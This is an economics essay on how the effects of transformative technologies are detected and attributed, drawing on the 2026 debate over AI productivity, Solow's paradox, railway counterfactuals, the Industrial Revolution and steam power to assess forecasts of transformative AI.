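# Detecting and attributing the effects of transformative technology, and what this means for forecasts of transformative AI

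## The question and the terms it needs

Economists who study the effects of a new technology have to both detect and attribute them. Detection means showing that a quantity such as output, employment or wages has changed by more than its usual variation. Attribution means showing how much of that change one factor caused. Both are easy for some technologies, but the effects of others, including steam power and computers, came as many small changes over decades, and economists had trouble even detecting them. This difficulty affects forecasts of "transformative AI", roughly artificial intelligence with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Some forecasters take the lack of a clear economic effect as a sign that such AI is far off. Others think it is weak evidence, because the effects of earlier major technologies also took a long time to become visible.

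### The dispute of February 2026

In the second week of February 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its count of the jobs that the American economy had added during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, took this as good news about AI in a Financial Times article titled "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible". *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his argument. Gross domestic product (GDP, the total output of the economy) was on course to grow by 3.7 per cent in the fourth quarter, and if fewer people than previously thought produced that output, each of them produced more. Brynjolfsson put US productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7 per cent, against an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade. High output from much less labour,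 he wrote, "is the hallmark of productivity growth" (quoted in Carrigan, 2026, *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it’s slightly terrifying*).

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, published the opposite view that Saturday (Fortune, 2026). "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data," he wrote in Apollo's *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*. He saw no sign of AI in the figures for employment, productivity or inflation. He also saw none in profit margins or expected earnings outside the seven technology giants that dominate the S&P 500 share index.

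The jobs revision removed 403,000 jobs from American payrolls of roughly 160 million, or about a quarter of one per cent, so it explains only a small part of the gap between 1.4 and 2.7. The rest has to come from strong growth in output. That output figure was still an estimate, and later revisions could reverse the gain.

Both men considered the productivity J-curve as a reason the figures might lag. In this pattern, measured productivity dips while firms spend on a new technology in ways the accounts do not record, such as retraining staff and rebuilding processes, then rises when that spending starts to increase output. Brynjolfsson thought the United States was entering the rise, which he called the "harvest phase". Slok wrote that there might be a J-curve for AI, but that there might not be.

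### Presence, detection, attribution

Three claims run together in this dispute, and each needs different evidence.

One claim is that the technology is present. Slok and Brynjolfsson agreed on that, and Slok's quip depends on it. Counts of users, sales and installed machines can show that the technology is present, but not what effects, if any, it has had.

Another claim is that something has changed. The evidence for this in February was thin, because productivity growth varies a lot from year to year and one good year may not be part of a trend. Brynjolfsson cautioned in the article that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth, so by his own standard the headline was stronger than his evidence supported.

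The last claim is that AI caused the change, and a run of good years would not settle it. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* makes the point that national figures can at best show a correlation with the spread of AI. It also raises a rival explanation, that the growth came from the enormous sums going into AI infrastructure and owed little to anyone's use of AI at work. (The same article notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI. That is a reason to check his reasoning, though hardly an argument against it.)

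The infrastructure explanation is hard to classify because AI did, in a sense, cause the building of data centres, but it did not necessarily make accountants or nurses more productive. An attribution therefore has to name the route by which the cause had its effect, as well as the cause itself. It also needs a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the technology, including the use of the next best alternative. Without the AI boom, investors would have put some of the money spent on data centres into something else, which would also have counted as output. AI's contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Comparing 2025 with 2015 gives a different quantity, which is usually the only one anyone can observe directly.

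Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics looked at a single sector, information and communication technology, where output rose in the third quarter while employment fell. He thought earlier job cuts probably reflected overhiring in the pandemic. But because the cuts had continued while the sector boomed, he concluded that AI was "making a large contribution to productivity growth", Ma reports. National totals would not have given him a reason to set aside the overhiring explanation. However, a surge in orders for computing would also raise the sector's output, whether or not its own programmers were working faster.

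A real effect can also go undetected. Brynjolfsson acknowledged that geopolitical or monetary trouble could offset the gains. AI would then have raised productivity above its counterfactual even though the published figure stayed flat. The risk of missing an effect is greatest when it is diffuse, meaning spread thinly over many activities and years.

### Productivity, and what Solow said about it

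Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because people work in a better way, or because they have more equipment to work with. To separate these, economists use growth accounting, which divides the growth of output among labour, types of capital and a remainder:

growth of output = (labour's share of income × growth of hours) + (capital's share × growth of capital) + growth of total factor productivity

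Total factor productivity is the part of output growth left after subtracting measured growth in labour and capital. Because it is a residual, it includes any errors in measuring output, labour or capital, though people often read it as the efficiency of the whole economy.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters for AI. Suppose that in one year hours grow by 1 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and output by 3 per cent, and that labour receives 70 per cent of income and capital 30 per cent. Labour productivity grows by about 2 per cent. Hours account for 0.7 percentage points of output growth and capital for 0.9, which leaves 1.4 for total factor productivity. If firms instead build data centres so fast that capital grows by 6 per cent, and nothing else changes, output grows by 3.9 per cent and labour productivity by about 2.9 per cent, but total factor productivity still grows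 by 1.4 per cent. *AI and the Economy* (2026) draws the same distinction on a graph. AI as additional capital moves an economy along its existing production curve, while AI that improves decisions, innovation and the use of resources shifts the whole curve upward. Brynjolfsson's 2.7 per cent, even if it holds, is compatible with either kind of change.

A general-purpose technology is one that is used across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. The usual examples are steam engines, electricity and computers. Many economists put AI in the same class, which leads them to expect a delay before its effects appear. In an interview with Fortune (2023), Brynjolfsson forecast that productivity growth would roughly double over the coming decade, and said that such technologies often take ten years or more to have their effect.

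Slok took his quip from Robert Solow, an economist who had already done much to create growth accounting. Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." After some trouble with misattributions, Yoram, in *Solow's computer age quote*, traced the line to page 36 of the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987. People usually quote the sentence alone, as a puzzle about computers, but in Solow (1987), *We'd Better Watch Out*, it comes at the end of a complaint about an argument. Solow was reviewing *Manufacturing Matters*, in which Stephen Cohen and John Zysman argued that programmable automation had revolutionized manufacturing and that American industry had failed to exploit it. They added that they did not need to show any break in productivity growth, since that would depend on how effectively firms used the technology. Solow called this a "cop-out".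 He granted that the revolution might be real ("That may even be so"), but he objected that Cohen and Zysman had excused themselves from the one test available, at a time when productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including Japan.

US labour productivity growth slowed from 3.4 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.2 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*. Total factor productivity growth also fell, from 2.2 per cent a year to 0.3 per cent a year in the period 1979 to 1994.

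Twelve years after the review, *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) assessed seven explanations that economists had offered, which differ on which step fails. In some, the failure is in presence, because computers were too small a share of the capital stock to be "everywhere" in any sense that counts for growth. In several, it is in detection. For example, banks and insurers used computers heavily, but nobody knew how to measure their output. Another explanation is that computers were less productive than people thought. Only one of the seven amounts to advice to wait, by analogy with electricity. Waiting did seem to work in this case. By March 2000, Solow was telling an interviewer that computers now appeared in the statistics, according to a New York Times article that a reader quotes beneath Yoram's post.

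### Four meanings of "transformative"

Even if Brynjolfsson was right on every point, 2.7 per cent a year is an ordinary rate for a good period in American history. Whether it is relevant to transformative AI depends on how that term is defined, and definitions differ greatly in what they imply an observer would see and when.

The best-known definition of transformative AI is Holden Karnofsky's, written in 2016 for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Luke Muehlhauser later wrote a note for the organisation to stress how large a transition this definition requires. On the six measures of human welfare and power that he charted, the change after the Industrial Revolution dwarfs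 the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. Such a change would be obvious afterwards but easy to miss at the start. Muehlhauser suggests in a footnote that the eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to occur.

"Comparable" is also hard to define. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) finds it far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring comparable change. World output grew by far more in the eighty years after 1940 than in the eighty after 1760, but few people would conclude from this that computers have already had a comparable effect.

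Karnofsky saw the difficulty and offered a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways. It could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of the world's wages. Or it could itself be the main driver of the transition, for example as a technology for surveillance or warfare. The second condition is about what AI can do, so a system could meet it in a laboratory without any change in employment or GDP. Karnofsky says that neither version strictly implies the other.

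Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's, defined transformative AI by its effect on growth. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes her definition as software that causes a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy, assuming that people use it everywhere it would be profitable. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* gives her meaning as AI that drives world output to grow by about 20 to 30 per cent a year. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 25 per cent doubles in just over three, a change that people could detect without a statistical test. The second version omits the assumption about use, so it covers only software that has already sped up growth. The first also covers software that would speed up growth if firms adopted it, even while regulation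 or habit keeps them from doing so.

Stanford's Digital Economy Lab reserves the term for an economic change that is at least as large as the Industrial Revolution and happens much faster. The speed makes detection easier, because a given change stands out more from the usual variation when it happens over fewer years. The lab's *Transformation Tracker* therefore follows twelve direct measures, including output growth, both kinds of productivity, interest rates and capital's share of income. As of July 2026, it showed no decisive evidence of transformation. Brynjolfsson is on the tracker's research team, and this result is consistent with his February article, because a productivity revival can be real and still fall far short of the change the tracker is designed to detect.

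The loosest of the four definitions comes from finance. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) define transformative AI as AI with a large and sustained impact on living standards, particularly through the growth of consumption or through existential risk. They don't specify how large the impact must be or whether it must be good or bad, so AI that slowed growth for decades would count, as would AI that killed everyone. A moderate but lasting change in growth might take many years to separate from noise in the consumption figures. They propose looking at bond prices instead, because investors who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save and will demand higher interest rates. Bond prices could therefore reflect expectations of the effect before it happens. However, in their model a coming catastrophe and an end to material scarcity move bond prices in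 the same way, so prices alone cannot distinguish them.

### Two inferences

People draw opposite conclusions from the flat figures by way of two general rules.

The sceptical rule is that if transformative AI were near, we would see it. Kokotajlo reports hearing that such AI must be at least five years away, because AI that will raise world growth enormously in a few years should already be raising it at least a little. The rule depends on continuity, the idea that an effect is small and then medium-sized before it becomes very large. Kokotajlo disputes the rule, arguing that growth follows capability after a lag of unknown length and that what matters for safety is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That point could come before growth accelerates, or years after. He offers this as a reason to doubt growth as a measure and does not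 claim to have shown which comes first. His argument also shifts the discussion from faster growth to the point of no return, so someone who defines "transformative" as 20 per cent growth can accept all of it and still expect smaller rises beforehand.

One reply is that large technologies always take time to show up in the productivity statistics. In support, Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes about 25 years of slow growth after the arrival of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine, and another 25 in the computer era, each followed by a decade of faster growth. But these technologies are already known to have succeeded. Many disappointing inventions were also absent from the productivity statistics, and stayed absent. Unless someone names a date by which the effect should appear, the reply is consistent with any figures, and Solow criticized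 Cohen and Zysman for arguing this way.

The appeal to delay also helps the case for transformative AI soon less than its users tend to suppose. A diffusion lag is the time between a technology becoming usable and its wide, effective use. If the lag is 25 years, flat figures in 2026 are expected and are no evidence that AI is unimportant. But the same lag, counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, puts the acceleration in the late 2040s. Anyone who expects explosive growth much earlier has to explain why AI will spread faster than electricity did, and can then no longer cite electricity's slow spread to explain why the figures are still flat.

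## Effects beyond dispute and effects still argued over

Some effects show quickly. Doctors accepted ether for anaesthesia and insulin for diabetes without randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, because patients did so much better than anyone had seen before. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) asked when doctors are right to be so confident. Their answer applies fairly well to technology, and helps explain why nobody disputes what an atomic bomb does to a city, while economists still disagree about what railways did for the United States.

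### Conditions for an undisputed effect

Glasziou and colleagues describe the problem as one of signal and noise. The noise is what a patient's condition would do anyway, and the signal is the change after treatment. They compare the two with a ratio:

rate ratio = rate of recovery during treatment ÷ rate of recovery without treatment

In the simplest example, a child came to a clinic with a plastic bead high in one nostril. At the nurse's suggestion, the mother closed the clear nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out in under ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put for 720 ten-second periods. Dividing the recovery rate during treatment by the rate before it would give an infinite ratio, because there were no earlier recoveries. Counting half a recovery instead gives 1 ÷ (0.5/720) = 1,440. If the bead was going to fall out by itself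 at a random moment in a two-hour period, the chance that it would do so during the ten seconds of treatment was 1 in 720.

Glasziou and colleagues propose accepting an effect without a trial if the rate ratio is above 10 and the probability that chance produced the difference is below 1 per cent. The figure of 10 comes from simulations in which hidden differences between patients had to be implausibly large to produce ratios beyond about 5 to 10. They call it a rule of thumb and ask for more work on it. The bead case meets both conditions, but they still wanted more than one case because people report successes more often than failures. They found a series in which the technique had worked for 15 of 19 children.

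The threshold of 10 is easier to pass than it looks. For a single patient with no earlier recovery, the formula reduces to twice the number of periods observed, so six uneventful periods give a ratio of 12. The rule about chance needs more than a hundred periods. Their second example, a port-wine stain (a kind of birthmark), passes the first rule but fails the second. A stain that stays the same for ten years and improves three months after laser treatment gives a ratio of 80. But ten years contain only 40 periods of three months, so by the reasoning they used for the bead, the chance of a coincidence is 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent, which is too high for the second rule. In single histories like these, a long and stable baseline is better evidence than a high ratio. They call the port-wine case "relatively convincing" and suggest settling any doubt by taking regular photographs and having examiners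 who don't know the dates pick the best one.

An effect is obvious when it is large compared with the usual variation, follows its cause quickly and interrupts a stable baseline. Effects on narrow outcomes are also easier to see. A hearing aid improves hearing at once, and nobody needs a trial to see it. Its effects on social life and quality of life are slower and less predictable because many other things influence them, and Glasziou and colleagues recommend trials for those effects.

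Evidence from outside trials misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, where the relative risks were only about 2 or 0.5. The US productivity growth rates in the February dispute differ by a similar ratio, since 2.7 per cent is 1.9 times the earlier average of 1.4 per cent. The comparison is loose, because growth rates vary continuously while recoveries are countable events. But national output resembles the conditions that Glasziou and colleagues class as fluctuating, such as eczema and depression, in which personal experience of a treatment is misleading.

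Even a dramatic effect doesn't show that a treatment is better than the alternatives. In their third example, an operation for severe heartburn cut the share of patients with abnormal test results from 95 per cent to 5 per cent, a ratio of about 20. The operation "obviously works", they write, but trials are needed to tell whether it works better than drugs or other operations. Economists face this harder question from the start, because their counterfactual includes the next best alternative.

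### The atomic bomb

In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent, and by 1960 it was 5 million times, according to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. A separate case study, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, fits an exponential trend to the power per kilogram of earlier explosives, starting with gunpowder. It estimates that this trend would have taken about 7,000 years to reach Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki. A straight-line trend, or an exponential one that leaves out gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years.

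The effect of nuclear weapons on explosive power meets all the conditions. Explosives had barely improved for centuries, the blast immediately followed detonation, and energy released per kilogram is a very narrow outcome. Physicists could also explain the increase, since nuclear reactions release vastly more energy per kilogram than chemical ones.

The jump disappears, however, when measured by explosive power per dollar, where AI Impacts found no clear progress. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. AI Impacts estimates that an additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. The evidence is weak on both sides of the comparison. The price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, and the cost of an atomic bomb comes from an anecdote about an exchange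 between an admiral and the Nagasaki pilot just before take-off, which put it at "about $25 million". A forum post, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, compares costs per death instead. It concludes that the wartime bombs were competitive with firebombing even with development costs included, and that by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper.

The bomb's political effects are much harder to establish. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August, and the emperor announced the surrender on 15 August. Historians still argue over how much the bombings and the Soviet declaration each contributed. Their effects are hard to separate because they happened within three days of each other, when Japan was already losing the war.

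It is harder still to tell whether nuclear weapons then kept the peace. AI Impacts quotes the military analyst Stephen Schwartz, who notes that some observers take the absence of a third world war as confirmation that the weapons were worth having. But world wars are so rare that their baseline rate is uncertain. Suppose they break out at random, at a constant average rate. At two per century, the chance of seeing none in the 81 years after 1945 is about 20 per cent, so their absence needs little explanation. At the rate of 1900 to 1945, which was two in 45 years, the chance is under 3 per cent, and something probably changed. Two wars are too few to choose between these rates. Even someone who accepts that the risk fell has only detected a change, and must still work out how much of it to attribute to nuclear weapons and how much to everything else that was new after 1945, including the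 American alliances and the United Nations.

### American railways

By 1890 investors had put about $8 billion into American railways. No one could doubt their presence, and many historians took it for granted that the country could not have grown as it did without them. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel tested this by asking what the United States would have lost if it had been forced to do without them in 1890. He called the answer the social saving:

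social saving = (cost of moving 1890 traffic by the next best means) − (cost of moving it by rail)

Without railways, goods would have moved by river, canal and wagon, and Fogel estimated that this would have reduced national output by 2.7 per cent. Much of the loss was the value of farmland that would have been too far from water to be worth farming. Manufacturing productivity was growing by 2.2 per cent a year, so the loss was equivalent to little more than a year's growth at that rate.

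Fogel had reason to think that his method overstated the loss. Suppose a farmer pays $1 to send a barrel of flour to the city by rail and would pay $3 by wagon. The social saving on the barrel is $2. But if flour sells for only $1.50 more in the city than at home, then without the railway the farmer would sell it at home and lose only 50 cents. Fogel assumed that all the traffic of 1890 would still have moved, so he counted the full $2 and believed that his estimate was an upper bound.

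Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, approached the question through the price of farmland. They could not simply compare counties that had a railway with counties that had none, because a new line in one county also changes what its neighbours can buy and sell. They measured each county's "market access" instead. Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation*, gives a simple approximation:

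market access of a county = the sum, over all other counties, of population ÷ (trade cost)^θ

Here θ measures how sharply trade falls as its cost rises. A county's market access grows when a distant line makes a large city cheaper to reach, even if the county itself gets no new track. If only land is fixed in place and quantity, landowners should receive the gains from better access, and land prices will reflect them. Using this reasoning, Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that the annual loss without railways would have been 3.2 per cent of output, which is close to Fogel's estimate.

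Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, also used market access but put the loss at 26.7 per cent. They worked with census manufacturing records instead of land prices, but the gap arises mainly because they count value that never reached landowners, which Fogel's method also leaves out. This value makes up all of their loss except the fall in land values, which in their model is worth 3.5 per cent of output a year, almost the same as before.

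That value depends on whether markets were efficient. In the average county, manufacturers spent 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of sales. Hornbeck and Rotemberg interpret most of the difference as a sign that factories were too small, for example because they could not borrow enough or kept prices above costs. Suppose a mill turns $80 worth of inputs into $100 worth of flour, and higher freight costs make it halve its output. That frees $40 of inputs for others to use, but the country loses $50 of flour. In an efficient market, the last barrel would have been worth only what it cost to make, so a small cut in output would have caused no loss beyond the higher transport cost. Rotemberg explains in NYU's *Spotlight* that inefficiency reverses the reasoning behind Fogel's upper bound, because the more traffic and production would have shrunk without railways, the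 larger the loss.

The other large assumption in Hornbeck and Rotemberg's 26.7 per cent estimate is that workers' welfare stays fixed and the population adjusts, since immigrants would have had less reason to come. In the model, the 1890 population is then 66 per cent smaller, about the size it was in the 1840s. A short calculation in the article shows that most of the loss comes from this shrinkage. The sales-weighted average gap between the value of output and the cost of inputs was 0.132 of revenue. Inputs fall by 1.11 log points, or about two thirds. Sales across the economy came to 1.6 times national output, because many goods pass through several firms. Multiplying these gives 0.132 × 1.11 × 1.6 = 0.234 log points, a loss of about 21 per cent. The remaining fifth of the total comes from production moving to counties where an extra dollar of inputs yielded less.

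If the population stays fixed, only the movement between counties is left, and the loss falls to 5.5 per cent. Adding Fogel's 2.7 per cent for the direct cost of transport gives 8.2, about three times his figure. This is the closest comparison with Fogel, who also kept the economy of 1890 at its actual size. The main estimates, all for 1890, are these:

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Loss without railways (% of output) |
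|---|---|---|
| Fogel | All 1890 traffic still moves; efficient markets | 2.7 |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Gains go to landowners; efficient markets; smaller population | 3.2 |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Inefficient markets; same population | 5.5, plus direct transport costs |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Inefficient markets; population 33% smaller | 14 |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Inefficiency in manufacturing only; workers' welfare fixed | 16.5 |
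| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Inefficient markets throughout; population 66% smaller | 26.7 |

If there were no inefficiency, Hornbeck and Rotemberg's addition to the loss would be zero, whatever happened to the population. They think the actual change in population would have been somewhere between their extremes. The 14 per cent estimate removes foreign-born residents and the white American-born children of foreign-born parents from the population. Workers would also have been 22 per cent worse off in that case.

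Hornbeck and Rotemberg report a 99 per cent confidence interval of 24.67 to 26.87 per cent for their largest estimate. This interval covers only chance variation in the records of counties and industries, and different assumptions change the result by more than twenty percentage points. The measured inefficiency deserves particular caution because, like total factor productivity, it is a residual. If the census missed some of a factory's costs, those costs would look like inefficiency and make railways seem more valuable. The article partly addresses this problem by treating capital, the hardest cost to measure, as free of inefficiency, which still leaves a loss of 20.2 per cent. However, the estimates leave out any effect that railways had on invention or on how well factories worked, so the true loss could be larger.

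They also tested the alternative Fogel had in mind, a wider system of canals built in place of the railways. In their model, these canals reduce the loss only from 26.7 to 23.5 per cent. Hornbeck gave essentially the same figures, 27 and 24 per cent, in his lecture slides of November 2025.

The dispute also affects how much one can learn from a technology's profits, which were among the figures Slok searched for signs of AI. Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculate that the railway companies kept only 7 per cent of the annual return their lines produced for society. If so, a technology can transform an economy while its owners receive very little of the return. But the 7 per cent depends on the contested estimate of the productivity gain. If only the gain in land value is counted, the same arithmetic puts the companies' share at about 41 per cent.

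More than sixty years after Fogel's book, economists agree on where the lines ran and roughly what freight cost, but their estimates of the railways' effect still differ by a factor of ten. Better records have helped them measure the effect on individual counties. Hornbeck and Rotemberg compared counties whose market access grew by different amounts between 1860 and 1880, and found that an increase one standard deviation larger raised a county's productivity by 20 per cent. But one county's growth may come partly at another's expense, and economists cannot tell from comparing counties what the whole country would have been like without railways. To estimate that, they need a model with assumptions about how efficient markets were and how many people would have come to the country without them.

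### What contemporaries saw of the Industrial Revolution

In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, the historian E. A. Wrigley writes that the Industrial Revolution, which began before the railways, was "curiously and instructively imperceptible to contemporaries". He says that an ordinary British man in the 1790s knew very well that France was having a revolution, but would have been astonished to learn that he was living through a more important one. According to Wrigley, the leading economists of the age, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, were unaware of the transformation and even argued that it could not happen.

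Their argument was a good one. Production needs labour, capital and land, and only the land is fixed. Almost everything came from land, including the wood that people burned to smelt iron and fire pottery. To produce more, a country had to farm worse land or work its good land harder, and either way each additional worker or pound of capital would yield less. Growth would slow and then stop. Ricardo held that "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land" would make the resulting squeeze on profits permanent.

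They also had a historical precedent. A century earlier, the Dutch economy, which was much like England's, had grown rich and then stalled. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley, 2003) compares the two. About 40 per cent of the Dutch labour force worked in agriculture in the 1670s, roughly the same share as in England in 1800. In 1700, 34 per cent of the Dutch lived in towns of at least 5,000 people, a larger share than in England in 1800, but by 1800 the Dutch share had fallen below 30 per cent. Nobody could have told from England's employment and urbanisation in 1800 alone that its economy would keep growing.

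Coal made the difference because it supplied heat, and later steam power, without using up land. The shift to coal was already well advanced. According to the table in Wrigley's VoxEU article, coal supplied about half of the energy used in England and Wales in the first decade of the eighteenth century and 79 per cent in the first decade of the nineteenth. But coal use per head rose at an even pace, roughly doubling every fifty years for three centuries, so there was no sudden break in the trend for contemporaries to notice, and nobody was collecting the figures anyway.

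Modern estimates of national output show little sign of a break either. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole concluded that British growth had accelerated sharply after 1785. Two decades later Nicholas Crafts revised their figures, and most of the acceleration disappeared. Wrigley reports Crafts's growth rates for output per head as 0.31 per cent a year between 1700 and 1760, 0.01 per cent between 1760 and 1780, 0.35 per cent between 1780 and 1801, and 0.52 per cent between 1801 and 1831. Wrigley calculates that output per head rose 29 per cent between 1760 and 1831, whereas Deane and Cole had estimated 87 per cent. The printed rates compound to about 26 per cent, a difference that rounding may explain. Total output did grow about twice as fast after 1780 as before 1760, but most of the increase went to feed and clothe a rapidly growing population.

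Riello and O'Brien (2004), in *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution*, report that before the first census, in 1801, a significant minority of educated Britons thought the population was standing still or falling. They find little awareness of a transition to a modern world among most of the aristocracy and governing elite, or among writers from Jane Austen to Wordsworth. This was partly because industry had hardly touched large parts of southern England, Wales, Scotland and Ireland, and the people who governed the country mostly lived on rural estates, with seasons in London and Bath. Many trades still used Tudor tools and methods, and steam engines spread only gradually.

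Smith's failure to notice the change is weaker evidence than Malthus's or Ricardo's. He published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776 and died in 1790, and Times Higher Education's *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise* points out that he barely lived long enough to see the change. Malthus and Ricardo had more opportunity to see it. Malthus published his *Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798, around the time when, as Wrigley notes, its argument was ceasing to apply to his own country.

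Other historians argue that people did notice the industrial revolution as it happened. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson, defending the idea of an industrial revolution against Crafts and his co-author Knick Harley, wrote that contemporaries had little doubt about the scale of industrial change. Riello and O'Brien also give evidence that contemporaries noticed. Patrick Colquhoun in 1814, and the factory owner and reformer Robert Owen soon afterwards, had some sense that society was breaking with its past. By 1819 the poet Robert Southey was complaining that the manufacturing system produced physical and moral evil in proportion to the wealth it created. Foreign visitors were even more struck by the change. Alexis de Tocqueville, approaching Manchester, counted thirty or forty factories on the hilltops, and the French socialist Flora Tristan described a 500-horsepower steam engine as a monster that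 filled the soul with terror.

Much of this evidence comes from after 1815, but the boldest claims about blindness concern the 1790s. Travellers also went to places where there was something to see. Riello and O'Brien read about ninety of their diaries and travelogues, and say the sample is not representative. The economist Michel Chevalier, who admired England, complained at the time that his fellow visitors marvelled at the ships and chimneys but never asked what had caused the wealth.

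The two sides may also be answering different questions. People could see a mill, a smoky town or the rise of Lancashire cotton, and they argued about them a great deal. It was much harder to see that these local changes belonged to one process that would reach the whole country. It was hardest to know that the growth would last, which Smith, Malthus and Ricardo denied. Ricardo could have accepted every report from Manchester and still expected growth to end, as it had in the Netherlands. In Wrigley's view, only Karl Marx's generation fully understood that output was rising fast and could be expected to keep rising.

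The term "industrial revolution" also caught on slowly. Riello and O'Brien trace it to French, Belgian and German observers, starting with Otto in 1799. Chaptal used it in 1819, Blanqui in 1837 and Engels in 1844. English writers adopted it widely only after Arnold Toynbee lectured on the subject in the early 1880s, about a century after the revolution's conventional starting date.

Karnofsky defines transformative AI by comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which was not plainly visible for its first several decades. An economist in 1801 with Crafts's figures would have found that output per head had grown by 0.35 per cent a year over the previous two decades, against 0.31 per cent in the first part of the eighteenth century, and could not reasonably have called that a change. Muehlhauser guesses that the outcome may have been all but guaranteed by 1810. Ordinary productivity growth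 therefore can't rule out that a transformation on this scale has begun.

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is less useful to those who expect AI to raise world growth to 20 or 30 per cent a year, since the Industrial Revolution escaped notice in the national totals largely because it was slow. An unremarkable growth rate is also not evidence of a coming transformation, since the Dutch economy showed many of the same outward signs as England's and then stalled. England differed in its growing use of coal, which in 1800 was easier to find in the accounts of the coal trade than in anything resembling a national growth rate.

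## How steam, electricity and computers reached the growth figures

Steam engines, electric motors and computers all spread for decades before economists could detect their effects in national growth rates. Growth accounting can estimate what each one contributed even when national growth shows no visible change, because it starts from records of the technology itself, such as the number of engines and what they cost to run. The estimates give a rough idea of how long a major technology takes to contribute significantly to growth, though they rest on assumptions that some economists reject.

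### The formula for one technology

In its basic form, growth accounting treats all capital alike. To study computers, economists separate them from other capital, and separate productivity gains in the industries that make computers from gains elsewhere. A technology's contribution to the growth of labour productivity is then:

contribution = (income share of the technology's capital × growth of that capital per worker) + (output share of the sector that makes it × growth of that sector's total factor productivity)

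The first term is the gain from using the technology, and the second is the gain from making it more efficiently. For example, if a technology's equipment earns 2 per cent of national income and the amount of equipment per worker grows by 10 per cent a year, using it adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. If the sector that makes the equipment has output worth 1.5 per cent of GDP and its total factor productivity grows by 5 per cent a year, more efficient production adds another 0.015 × 5 = 0.075 points. The total is 0.275 points, which is well within the normal year-to-year variation in growth.

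A new technology adds little to economic growth at first, however fast it grows, because its share of national income is small. If equipment that earns 0.1 per cent of national income grows by 40 per cent a year, it adds only 0.04 percentage points to annual growth. If it grows by 20 per cent a year, its income share has to reach 5 per cent before it adds a full point.

A new technology's share of the value of capital also rises slowly, because falling prices cancel much of the growth in quantity. The growth rates in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (Oliner and Sichel, 1994) imply that the quality-adjusted quantity of computing equipment in American business grew more than 500-fold between 1970 and 1993. Over the same years, its share of the nominal value of business equipment and buildings rose from 0.8 to 2.0 per cent.

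The official data easily gave a different impression. Computers made up 17.8 per cent of business investment in 1993 when measured in 1987 prices, but 7.6 per cent in current prices, the ones firms actually paid. Oliner and Sichel point out that the constant-price share depends on which year's prices are used, and that almost any share can be obtained by choosing the right year. Growth accounting therefore uses current-price shares.

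### Steam in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) applies the formula to Britain's stationary engines and railways to find when steam contributed most to growth, using horsepower to measure the stock of engines. Between 1760 and 1800, steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 per cent a year, but income from the engines was only about 0.1 per cent of national income, so this increase added 0.004 percentage points to annual growth. Between 1870 and 1910, horsepower per worker grew more slowly, at 3.9 per cent a year, but the contribution was about twenty times larger because the engines' share of income had reached 2.2 per cent.

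Crafts used Fogel's idea of a social saving to estimate the gain from cheaper steam power. A horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill about £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, both in 1900 prices. Multiplying the difference by the 9.66 million horsepower in use at the end of the period gives about £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. That is roughly 0.05 percentage points a year over forty years.

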